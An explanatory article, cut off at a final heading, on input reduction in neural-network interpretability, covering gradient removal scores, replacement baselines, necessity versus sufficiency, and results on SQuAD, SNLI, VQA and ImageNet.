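# Reducing a model's input with gradients while its confidence stays high

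## What input reduction is and what it was meant to show

Input reduction is a technique for finding how much of an input a trained machine-learning model needs to give the same answer. A researcher removes the part of the input that seems to matter least, runs the model again, and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. What remains is the reduced input. Researchers have used the technique on sentences, photographs, DNA sequences and the prompts of large language models.

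A well-known example comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They used SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model has to mark the words in a paragraph that answer a question. One paragraph says that in 1899 John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a new lighting system, and that Tesla instead spent the money on his experiments at Colorado Springs. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model correctly marks "Colorado Springs experiments", with a probability of 0.78. Feng and colleagues then kept the paragraph the same and deleted words from the question until only "did" remained. The model still marked "Colorado Springs experiments", and the probability rose to 0.91.

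A person with only the paragraph and the word "did" could not tell which fact to look up. But the paragraph was not shortened, and it contains only a handful of phrases that could be answers. The example therefore shows only that "did" is enough for that model to keep its answer when it also has that paragraph.

### The basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. It learns from examples that already have the right label. The SQuAD model works similarly, using one classifier to pick the first word of the answer and another to pick the last. For each input, a classifier computes a probability for every label and chooses the most probable one as its answer. Confidence, which input reduction tracks throughout, is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose on the full input.

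A feature is one removable unit of the input: a word, a token (a word or word fragment that a language model treats as one unit), a pixel, or a square patch of an image. The researcher chooses the unit, and the choice affects the result. As Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) point out in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a search over a grid of fixed patches finds a small combination of patches, and those patches are likely to include pixels that a finer search would drop.

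Attribution means scoring the features of an input by their influence on the model's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, with the influential words or pixels in stronger colours. The direct way to score a feature, called leave-one-out, is to delete it, run the model again, and record how far confidence falls. This takes one run per feature, which is quick for a ten-word question but slow for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which needs 50,176 runs.

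The gradient gives a faster estimate of what leave-one-out measures. It is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input value changes, and software can compute it for all the values at once, in a single backward pass through the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains its meaning with a simple case. If a model's score for a label were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counts. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. If a pixel has a large gradient, changing it slightly changes the score a lot. Deleting a pixel or a word may be a large change, however, so the estimate can be inaccurate.

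### Necessary features and sufficient features

A set of features is necessary if removing it changes the model's answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the same answer when every other feature is removed. A set can have either property without the other.

Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier needs only one such word to label the review positive. Each word is then sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other would be enough. If the classifier needs two such words, each is necessary but not sufficient. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) generalizes both cases. It describes several functions, each of which depends on its own group of features and reaches the decision threshold only when the whole group is present. If the model's confidence is the maximum of these functions, each group is sufficient by itself.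 If it is the minimum, all the groups are needed. In the maximum case, someone who deleted features one at a time would find that no single deletion changes the decision, and might conclude that nothing in the input matters.

For images, Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, distinguish the smallest sufficient region, which alone allows a confident classification, from the smallest destroying region, whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is very small, with one seal visible and parts of a face with whiskers. The classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence, although Dabkowski and Gal say even a human would struggle to recognise it. The destroying region is much larger because it has to include the evidence for all the seals.

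A stricter definition appears in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024). Write f(S) for the model's average prediction when only the features in S keep their values and the others take values drawn from some reference distribution. Write f(all) for the prediction on the full input, f(none) for the average prediction when no feature is kept, and f(rest) for the average when everything except S is kept. For a small tolerance ε, and with distance measured as a plain difference:

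- S is sufficient if |f(S) − f(all)| ≤ ε.
- S is necessary if |f(rest) − f(none)| ≤ ε.

A set S is necessary in this sense only if, without it, the model does no better than it would with no information about the input. A changed answer is not enough. A sufficient set fails this test whenever the features outside it also carry evidence. The paper proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if one of them keeps its property however many features are added to it, and if ε is less than half the distance between f(all) and f(none). Neural networks are not guaranteed to meet the first condition, because confidence can fall when a word is restored. In the Tesla example, the model is less confident given the full question than given only "did".

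If x is a necessary cause of y, it does not follow that y is a sufficient cause of x, as Watson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. Causes differ in this way from propositional logic, where "x is necessary for y" is the same statement as "y is sufficient for x".

The difference also appears in current language models. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks, matching a client to one of 13 financial advisors using 18 facts about the client and rating a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. For each factor, they measured how often the output changed when they altered only that factor, and how often it stayed the same when they kept that factor and masked or deleted the others. They then ranked the three factors each model had named as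 most influential by each measure and compared the two rankings. The correlation between the rankings was 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task and 0.38 to 0.87 for prompt risk, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A ranking of three items is coarse, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the advisor correlations are far lower than they would be if the two measures were interchangeable.

Input reduction mixes necessity and sufficiency. It chooses what to delete next by estimating the effect of removing single features, which is a question about necessity. The set it ends with is sufficient, but the procedure doesn't show that it is also necessary. For example, the model keeps its Tesla answer when only "did" is left, but deleting "did" from the full question might not have changed that answer.

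### From heatmaps to stress tests

Researchers stripped down images before they tried the idea on text. Vision researchers had long simplified pictures to learn which information people need for recognition, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used this approach to study a network that labels scenes. They cut each image into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct label's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The remaining segments made sense for the scene. When human annotators had outlined the segments, the bed survived in 87% of bedrooms and a bookcase in 96% of bookstores. But because those segments were whole objects, whatever survived had to be something a person could name, which later searches over single pixels did not guarantee.

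Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied leave-one-out to words and drew heatmaps of the scores. Their sentiment models for film reviews reacted most to words such as "loved" and "greatest", as a reader would hope. They also trained a search to find the fewest words whose removal flips the model's decision, which tests whether a set of words, rather than a single word, is necessary. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, did something similar for images, looking for the smallest region whose deletion suppresses a label's score. Both methods were meant to explain decisions, and Li and colleagues also wanted to analyze errors. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them, and these helped identify the kinds of sentence that misled it.

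Heatmaps highlight the words with the highest scores. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the words with the lowest scores and watched what happened to the model's answer. On SQuAD and two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about photographs, they could often cut the text to one or two words with little change in the model's confidence. They regarded input reduction as a way to expose overconfidence and to test how far one can trust explanations that rely on a model's confidence, not as a way to explain the model's answers.

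Carter and colleagues had the opposite aim in 2019. They wanted to justify individual decisions, such as those on bail and loan applications, and proposed the sufficient input subset (SIS), a minimal set of features that keeps the model's output at or above a chosen threshold when a neutral value replaces everything else. One input can have several such subsets with no features in common, and the method collects them until the remaining features no longer support the decision. They preferred this to searching for features whose omission changes the decision. They argued that omitting features can produce artifacts that are hard to interpret, and that the features selected this way still depend on the rest of the input for their effect. In tests on DNA, their subsets matched known protein-binding patterns more closely than those chosen by rival methods, which is good evidence that a reduced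 input can capture a real pattern in the data.

Much of the same team then applied the method to image models. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers of small photographs remained at least 99% confident on sets averaging under 5% of the pixels, in which people could recognize almost nothing. They called this overinterpretation, meaning a confident decision based on features in which people see no evidence for it. Their motivating case was a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to rely on the rulers dermatologists place beside suspicious moles. Because a pattern like the ruler can be perfectly reliable within one collection of images, they examined the benchmark as well as the model. Feng and colleagues had not examined whether the words left after reduction reflected regularities of the dataset,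 and Carter and colleagues identify this as the difference between the two studies. They also respond to the objection that an interpretability method should produce something interpretable. If a model relies on a meaningless scatter of pixels, a method that returns a tidy object would mislead its users.

Recent work still serves both purposes and has added others. Kelly and colleagues use minimal sufficient pixel sets to compare 15 image models, and generally avoid the word "explanation", partly because many of the sets are so small. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) remove an average of 65.3% of the characters from the worked examples in language-model prompts while requiring equivalent output. Researchers who study the internals of networks also ask which components are enough to preserve a behaviour, a parallel that *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*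 (2026) draws explicitly. There is usually more than one such set of components, just as one review or photograph may contain several sufficient subsets.

### The puzzle

If attribution scores reflect importance, deleting the low-scoring features should leave the important ones, and people should be able to see from them why the model answered as it did. Often, what remains makes no sense to people. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (2023) repeated this test with a model that turns arithmetic word problems into equations. The model still produced the right equation with 99% confidence after one problem had lost almost all its words, leaving "his number0 each his number1 many" (the numbered items stand for the quantities in the text). Among the problems the model could solve, a median of 68.1% of the words had been removed by the time the equation became wrong.

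In other results, the reduced input still makes sense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) used input reduction to explain a sentiment model and reported that most of the reduced sentences it examined allowed a meaningful interpretation. That study never deleted the phrase naming the thing under review, so every remainder kept some meaning. The DNA results did not have this advantage. Nonsense is therefore common but not inevitable, and any account of the puzzle has to cover the cases where the remainder is sensible.

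Part of the problem may be how people read heatmaps. A heatmap scores the words of the complete sentence, while input reduction computes new scores after every deletion. Feng and colleagues found that these scores can shift sharply when a single unimportant word is removed, so a word that ranked high at the start may rank lowest two steps later and be deleted next. This explains why the remaining words don't match the heatmap, but not why the model is still so confident.

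### The steps of the task

An input reduction consists of six steps, and the investigator repeats the ranking and removal many times before stopping.

1. Rank the features by removal score, the estimated fall in confidence if a feature goes. The estimate can come from a gradient or from leave-one-out.
2. Replace: choose what will stand where a feature was. A deleted word can simply leave a gap that closes up, but an image needs some value at every pixel, such as zero or the dataset average.
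3. Remove the lowest-scoring feature, or a batch of them, and run the model on what remains.
4. Stop when the answer changes or confidence drops below the threshold, and return to the last input that passed. Some searches continue until nothing remains and then add features back until the threshold is met.
5. Check the reduced input by running the model on it once more, and by testing whether it could be smaller and whether a different search would have ended somewhere else.
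6. Interpret the remainder, which means deciding whether it reveals a pattern in the data, a fault in the model or a product of the search.

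## Ranking features with a gradient and replacing them

A feature's removal score depends on what takes the feature's place, so the researcher has to choose the replacement before the ranking means anything.

### From the exact score to an estimate

Let x be the input, x_i its feature number i, y the answer the model chose on the full input, and f(y | x) the probability the model gives to that answer. Feng and colleagues define the exact removal score as

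f(y | x) − f(y | x without i).

A positive score means that confidence falls when the feature goes. A negative score means that confidence rises. Leave-one-out computes this number exactly.

Let z_i be the replacement value, so that "x without i" means x with z_i in the place of x_i. Close to x, a straight line approximates the model's output, and the gradient ∂f/∂x_i gives its slope in the direction of feature i. Moving the feature from x_i to z_i therefore gives

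f(y | x without i) ≈ f(y | x) + (z_i − x_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

Subtracting both sides from f(y | x) gives the estimate:

removal score ≈ (x_i − z_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

The bracket is the distance the feature has to move, and the gradient is the change in confidence per unit of movement. If a feature consists of several numbers, such as a pixel's three colour values, the dot represents a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds the results.

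For example, pixels A and B might both have a replacement value of 0. Pixel A has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.03, so its estimated removal score is 0.06. Pixel B has a value of −1 and a gradient of 0.05, so its score is −0.05. Input reduction removes B first because its negative score means that confidence should rise without it. Ranking by gradient size alone would rate B as more important than A.

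The estimate is exact for a weighted sum of features. Carter and colleagues (2019) analyzed this case for any model whose output rises with such a sum. If every feature has an average of zero and removed features are replaced with that average, backward selection keeps the features with the largest products of weight and value, and no other set of the same size gives higher confidence. A feature like pixel B, whose value lowers confidence in the answer, never enters a sufficient set.

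Because deep networks are not weighted sums, the accuracy of the estimate has to be measured. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) measures it for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on eight chains of reasoning about school arithmetic problems. The experimenters shrank the model's internal vector for one token at one layer by a fraction ε, then compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with the fall predicted from the gradient.

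In the quarter of cases where full removal mattered most, the median result stayed within about 10% of the prediction, even when the vector shrank to zero. That is encouraging, but individual errors could still be large. The token's vectors at the other layers also kept their values, so removing a token from the prompt is a bigger change.

### The same estimate in two methods

A language model represents each word or token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. To score a word, Feng and colleagues take the dot product of its embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding. This is the formula above with z_i = 0.

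Their search then deletes the word, which differs from setting its embedding to zero because the later words move up one place. The difference seems to have mattered little in their case, since they report that the estimate selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

Batched Gradient SIS is a faster search for sufficient input subsets in large images, which Carter and colleagues introduced in their study of overinterpretation. It takes the gradient with respect to a mask instead of the pixels. The mask M has one entry per pixel, 0 if the pixel is visible and 1 if it is hidden, and the model receives x_i(1 − M_i). For a visible pixel, the chain rule gives

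∂f/∂M_i = −x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

Hiding a pixel changes M_i from 0 to 1, a step of length one, so the mask gradient equals the estimated change in confidence. The removal score is the estimated fall in confidence, so it is the mask gradient with the opposite sign. The algorithm removes pixels with the lowest removal scores first, which means sorting them in descending order of mask gradient. In the example, pixel A has a mask gradient of −0.06 and pixel B has one of +0.05, so B is removed first, as before. Sorting in ascending order would start with the pixels that support the answer most.

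The sign also helps to explain a result that Carter and colleagues call surprising. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the search often eliminated the most salient pixels first. If salience means the size of the gradient, the sorting rule would produce this result, because it first removes the pixels that push hardest against the answer. The 2019 study found the same tendency with exact scores, in a model that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. The first words removed were generally evidence against the model's decision. Confidence can therefore rise early in a reduction because the search removes the counter-evidence first.

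### What each method costs

When n features remain, each step takes n forward passes with leave-one-out, but only one forward and one backward pass with the gradient. A backward pass takes only a small constant multiple of the compute of a forward pass.

The difference grows over a whole reduction. Removing all n features one at a time by leave-one-out takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 forward passes. A ten-word question needs 55 forward passes this way, or ten forward-and-backward passes with gradients, and both are quick. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 features, so leave-one-out would need about 4 billion forward passes. Removing 100 pixels after each gradient computation takes 895 rounds. With this batch size, Carter and colleagues needed one to two minutes to find a sufficient subset for each of 32 images.

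Long prompts raise the same problem for language models. *AttriBoT* (2024) points out that leave-one-out over all the sources in a prompt can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the response. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) look for a method between leave-one-out and a straight-line estimate from the gradient, which can understate the effect of a deletion. They treat the gradient as the first term of a Taylor series, which describes a curve by its slope, its curvature and so on. They then estimate the later terms from derivatives in random directions.

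If those later terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of model evaluations depends on the desired accuracy, not the prompt's length. It grows as √log(1/ε)/ε for an error of about ε. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. Their small experiment used a prompt of 12 passages, only one of which held the answer. The plain gradient already ranked that passage first, and they note that 12 exact runs might have been faster at this size.

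### When either of two words is enough

Even a perfect removal score describes the loss of one feature while all the others stay. The review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word is enough, shows what this does to the ranking. Let a be 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is not, let b do the same for "wonderful", and let the model's confidence be

p = σ(6(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) − 3),

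where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The expression 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) equals 1 if at least one of the words is present and 0 if both are missing. With a replacement value of 0, the estimated removal score of "superb" is

a · ∂p/∂a = a · 6(1 − b) · p(1 − p),

and the score of "wonderful" has the same form with a and b exchanged. With both words present, 1 − a and 1 − b are both zero, so both estimates are zero.

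| Words present | Confidence p | Estimated score of each remaining word | True score of each remaining word |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.953 | 0 | 0 |
| "wonderful" only | 0.953 | 0.27 | 0.905 |
| neither | 0.047 | – | – |

Removing "superb" changes nothing, as the estimate predicted, but the model's output now depends entirely on "wonderful". Its estimate rises from 0 to 0.27, while its true removal score is 0.905.

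The table contains two different problems. The zeros in the top row are correct, and leave-one-out would return them too, but it would be a mistake to add them up and conclude that both words can be removed. The methods of Liaw and colleagues would not prevent this mistake, because they improve the estimate for removing one piece of the prompt, and here that estimate is already right. Whether both words can be removed depends on how they interact, which no single-word score measures.

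The gradient estimates a drop of 0.27 instead of the true 0.905 because σ saturates. It is almost flat near the top of its range, so its slope at p = 0.953 is a poor guide to the long drop further down. On the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), there is no flattening, and the estimate and the true drop are both 6. This kind of error doesn't affect the ranking, because switching from log-odds to probability multiplies every feature's gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p). It does matter for predicting when confidence will cross a threshold, which requires running the model again.

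A search should therefore recompute the scores after each removal. Feng and colleagues call such shifts in real models' scores second-order sensitivity.

Removing features in batches brings the danger back. In the example, a batch of two would remove both words because both have zero scores, and confidence would drop from 0.953 to 0.047 in one step. Photographs contain many such pairs, since neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. Carter and colleagues removed 100 pixels at a time from ImageNet photographs but only one at a time from the much smaller images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their search can recover from a bad batch by putting pixels back until confidence is high enough, but the resulting sufficient subset may be larger than one from the exhaustive search.

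Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the replacement values to the real input and then multiplies by x_i − z_i. In the two-word example it gives each word 0.45, half of the total drop, and so reflects that the words matter. But it needs several gradient computations for every ranking, and it can still miss features that matter. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), with zeros as replacements. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 because their effects cancel all along the line, even though replacing either one alone would change the output from 0 to 1.

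### What to put in a feature's place

The replacement value z_i appears in the estimate only in the difference x_i − z_i, so trying another value does not require computing a new gradient. The change can still alter the ranking a great deal.

| Replacement | What multiplies the gradient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | x_i, as a stand-in | Later words change position |
| Zero | x_i | Zero may have a meaning, such as black |
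| Dataset mean | x_i − mean | The average may resemble no real feature |
| Value sampled from the dataset | x_i − mean, on average | Results vary from draw to draw |
| Blurred copy of the image | x_i − blurred x_i | Colours and rough shapes remain visible |

A feature that already equals its replacement gets a score of zero, however much the model relies on it. If the replacement is black, the black pixels of a panda's ears score zero. If it is a blurred copy, a clear sky scores close to zero because blurring hardly changes it. The word "zero" can also be misleading, because its meaning depends on how the images were normalized. Carter and colleagues normalized theirs so that the dataset mean became zero, which makes the two rows of the table the same.

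The ranking and the removal should use the same replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a version of this for linear models, using a common test that removes the most important features first and scores the ranking by how quickly the output falls. The best order comes from multiplying gradient and input if removal sets a feature to zero, but from the weights alone if removal adds uniform noise. A ranking method can therefore do well or badly on this test because of the replacement the tester chose.

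In 2019 Carter and colleagues compared several replacements on the beer reviews. They picked a word at random from a random review, replaced it, and recorded the change in the predicted rating, which ran from 0 to 1. They did this 10,000 times, using either the mean embedding of the whole vocabulary or another word drawn according to its frequency. The average change was −0.00070 with the mean embedding (standard deviation 0.013) and −0.00074 with sampled words (standard deviation 0.018). They chose the mean embedding, which gives the same result every time and doesn't require repeated sampling.

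They also tried a zero embedding, the embedding of the padding symbol that fills up short texts, and deletion. All three changed the predictions more than the mean did. They concluded that these replacements carry more information for the model, and that a good replacement should carry as little as possible.

This is reasonable support for using the mean as a default. But the test replaced only one word at a time, and most single words in a long review hardly affect its rating. By the end of an input reduction, almost every word has been replaced, so small differences between replacements could add up. An input made mostly of average values may also be unlike anything the model saw in training.

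Sampling can either ignore the other features or draw a replacement value that fits them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* notes that ignoring them can produce unrealistic combinations when features are correlated, while drawing a value that fits changes what the test measures. Suppose an image generator fills a hole in a photograph of a face by drawing a new eye. The picture stays realistic and the classifier keeps its answer, but the test no longer shows what the classifier does without an eye. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adds that such elaborate replacements can introduce their own artifacts.

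In a language model, a token can be partially removed without a replacement value. Liaw and colleagues leave the token in place and gradually reduce the model's attention to it, so the other tokens keep their positions. They say there is no consensus on how to do this kind of partial removal, and that some versions would break the stability condition their guarantee depends on.

No replacement has proved best everywhere. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes earlier comparisons in which zero gave poor and unreliable results and averages did better, though the right choice depended on the task. In medicine, the absence of a feature can itself be a diagnostic sign. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tried the image's own mean, the midpoint of its range, and the average of healthy patients' scans.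 The results of its removal tests changed with the replacement, so it abandoned such tests as a measure of quality for its data. For input reduction, repeating the search with a second replacement is a sensible precaution to check whether the same features survive.

### Whether gradients find useful features

All of this assumes that the gradient carries information about which features matter. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested this for the simplest ranking, which orders pixels by the size of their gradient and ignores its sign and the pixel's value.

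They built on a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. ROAR masks the top-ranked pixels throughout a dataset and trains a new model on the masked images, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to the model. If the ranking was good, the new model should do badly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests of its kind, though it takes a lot of compute because every measurement requires training a model.

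In their version, DiffROAR, Shah and colleagues kept only the top k% of pixels in every image, set the others to zero, trained a new network and measured its accuracy. Then they did the same with the bottom k% and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference is positive for a useful ranking and averages zero for a random one.

The results varied with the network and the data. For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive at every level below 100%. On small pictures of clothing, the gradient did no better than a random ranking at most levels. For standard residual networks, a widely used type of image classifier, the difference was negative below k = 40% on both CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. In those cases, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

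To find out why, Shah and colleagues made a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, stacked in random order. Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the meaningless half almost never changed their answers. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both halves. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for cases where the gradient highlights places in an image because useful features appear there in *other* images of the dataset.

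They also prove in a simplified setting that leakage can occur. In its simplest form, each input has ten positions. One of the first five contains +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others contain 0. The trained network has equally large gradients at all of the first five positions, so the size of the gradient can't identify which one contains the label. The removal score used in input reduction can, because it multiplies the gradient by the value at each position, and only the position with the label has a nonzero score.

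Real images rarely have such zeros. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) still found feature leakage when using integrated gradients, which also multiplies by x_i − z_i. Shah and colleagues had obtained clearly positive results from adversarially trained networks, which learn to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs, but the 2024 paper found that this robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) likewise found that gradients make sense to people only at intermediate levels of robustness.

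Cai and colleagues re-examined the retraining tests and argue that ROAR underrates good rankings, because removing the features with the highest positive scores leaves those with strongly negative scores. These often show parts of the object too, and the new model learns from them. Keeping the top-ranked features and discarding the rest avoids the problem. With that rule, integrated gradients consistently beat the bare gradient on three small image datasets. The criticism doesn't apply to DiffROAR's evidence against the bare gradient, because DiffROAR already keeps features instead of removing them and ignores the signs of their scores.

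On full-size ImageNet photographs, Cai and colleagues found that multiplying the gradient by the input worked better than the gradient alone for ResNet50, a residual network. For SwinT, a transformer, input times gradient performed much like integrated gradients, which was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. They suggest saturation and cancellation between features as possible causes. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), also reports that input times gradient often scores poorly in removal tests, while covering parts of the image and running the model again generally scores well. These tests slightly favour the covering method because it directly measures what they score.

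These studies rank the pixels once, on the complete image. Input reduction ranks them again after each removal, and it aims to preserve one network's answer rather than to find pixels from which a new network could learn. Gradients can do very well on that narrower task. Carter and colleagues used their gradient search to keep 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph. Inception v3 then labelled 73.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 77.2% when given the whole photographs and 0.75% when given a random 10% of the pixels. For ResNet50 the figures were 45.1%, 76.1% and 0.28%, so the method's success depends heavily on the network.

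A poor ranking can make the reduced input larger than necessary or change which features remain. The search runs the model on each set before accepting it, so it will not accept an insufficient set even if the ranking is poor.

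## Reducing a sentence word by word

Questions and photo captions are short enough for a reader to follow a whole reduction and see where the text stops making sense. Feng and colleagues designed their search for texts of this length, and later studies reused it with small changes.

### The search

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer. This answer stays fixed for the rest of the search, whether it is right or wrong.
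2. Estimate each remaining word's removal score from the gradient.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on the shortened text and compare its answer with the recorded one.
5. If the answer is the same, return to step 2 and compute new scores. If it has changed, stop and go back to the last text that kept the answer.

For SQuAD, "the same" answer means exactly the same words of the paragraph. The search accepts a reduced text only if the model still gives its original answer, so the model is necessarily as accurate on the reduced texts as on the full ones. The equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model understands the fragments.

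Deleting only the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end, because that deletion may change the answer when deleting a different word would not. To reach shorter texts, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which tries several deletions at each step and carries several shortened versions forward. When L words remain, the search considers the b lowest-scoring words, where

b = max(1, min(k, L − 3))

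and k is the maximum beam size. They set k to 5 because larger beams gave comparable results. The search then considers five words as long as the text has at least eight, four words when it has seven, three when it has six and two when it has five. From four words down it considers only one, so every reduction ends with the basic procedure. Beam search usually finds shorter texts than the basic procedure would, but it does not guarantee the shortest text that keeps the answer.

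Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, used a maximum beam size of three and found that larger beams rarely gave different results. They stopped only when deleting any one of the remaining words would change the answer. This is stricter than stopping as soon as deleting the lowest-scoring word would change it.

### Three tasks with two-part inputs

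Feng and colleagues tested the search on three tasks. Each task's input has two parts, and they removed words from only one.

| Task | Part they reduced | Part they left whole | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | question | paragraph | words from the paragraph |
| SNLI | hypothesis | premise | one of three labels |
| VQA | question | image | usually a word or a few words |

SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The model was the Document Reader from the DrQA system. It reads the paragraph with a recurrent network, which processes words in order and carries information from one to the next. It also measures how closely each paragraph word matches the words of the question. Two classifiers then give probabilities for the first and last words of the answer, and the model chooses the span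 for which the product of these two probabilities is highest.

SNLI is a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) gave crowd workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption is the premise and each new one is a hypothesis. The labels for the three pairs are entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", their example of an entailment is "There are animals outdoors", and their example of a contradiction has the pets sitting on a couch. The model, BiMPM, reads both sentences with a recurrent network, compares them in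 several ways and combines the comparisons.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about pictures. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions on some 250,000 images. The model here, called Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, processes the image with one network and the question with a recurrent network, then uses both results to decide which regions of the image to weight most heavily.

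One reason not to shorten the paragraph in SQuAD is that the answer consists of words from it, so deleting words can delete the answer. Longpre and colleagues point out that protecting the answer's words doesn't help, because the search could then remove everything else and leave the answer as the model's only choice. This problem does not arise for SNLI or VQA, where the answer is not part of the text. Feng and colleagues chose tasks with paired inputs so that the results would be easy to judge, since one word is obviously too short to be a question about a paragraph or a picture. They report similar results for two tasks with a single input, classifying the sentiment of reviews and answering quiz questions.

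### How short the text gets, and what happens to confidence

| Task | Mean length before | Mean length after | Confidence after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.5 words | 2.27 words | slightly lower |
| SNLI | 7.5 words | 1.50 words | slightly lower |
| VQA | 6.2 words | 2.30 words | higher |

The search removed about four fifths of the words in SQuAD and SNLI, and a little under two thirds in VQA. A question mark counts as a word, and the search can delete it too.

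Some of the reduced inputs make more sense than others. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" became "Where", and "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" became "Who the defeat the". A question about the colour of a skier's backpack became "color". But "what is the man riding", asked of a picture of a man on an elephant, became "man riding", which most people would understand. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black shirt, the hypothesis is that his shirt is blue, and the search leaves only "blue". A person who could see the premise would pick the same word to justify the label "contradiction".

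Larger models with extensive pretraining behaved similarly. Longpre and colleagues reduced SQuAD questions for BERT and XLNet, two language models pretrained on large collections of text before being trained on questions. The average question shrank from 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet, compared with 2.04 for DrQA. In 85% of cases BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original. The most common reduced question was an empty string, which accounted for 40% of cases. In those cases the model kept its answer when given only the paragraph.

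The averages hide some large drops in confidence, which can happen because the search only requires the model's answer to stay the same. In an SNLI example, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model correctly answers "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. When the search reduces the hypothesis to "dancing", the model gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.706. The odds in favour of its answer fall from about 42:1 to 2.4:1.

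With three labels, the model can keep its answer at any confidence above one third, as long as neither of the other labels scores higher. A search for a sufficient input subset with a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected "dancing" and kept more of the sentence. The contradiction lay in "Two man", since the premise describes a man and a woman. Without those words, the hypothesis agrees with the premise and the sensible label would be "entailment", but the model still answers "contradiction".

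Single examples are a poor guide to whether confidence typically rises or falls. Feng and colleagues twice describe a VQA question about the colour of a flower, which the search cuts to "flower ?". Confidence falls from 0.827 to 0.819 in one description and rises from 0.847 to 0.918 in the other. The comparison over the whole dataset is better evidence, and it shows an increase for VQA.

### One reduction, line by line

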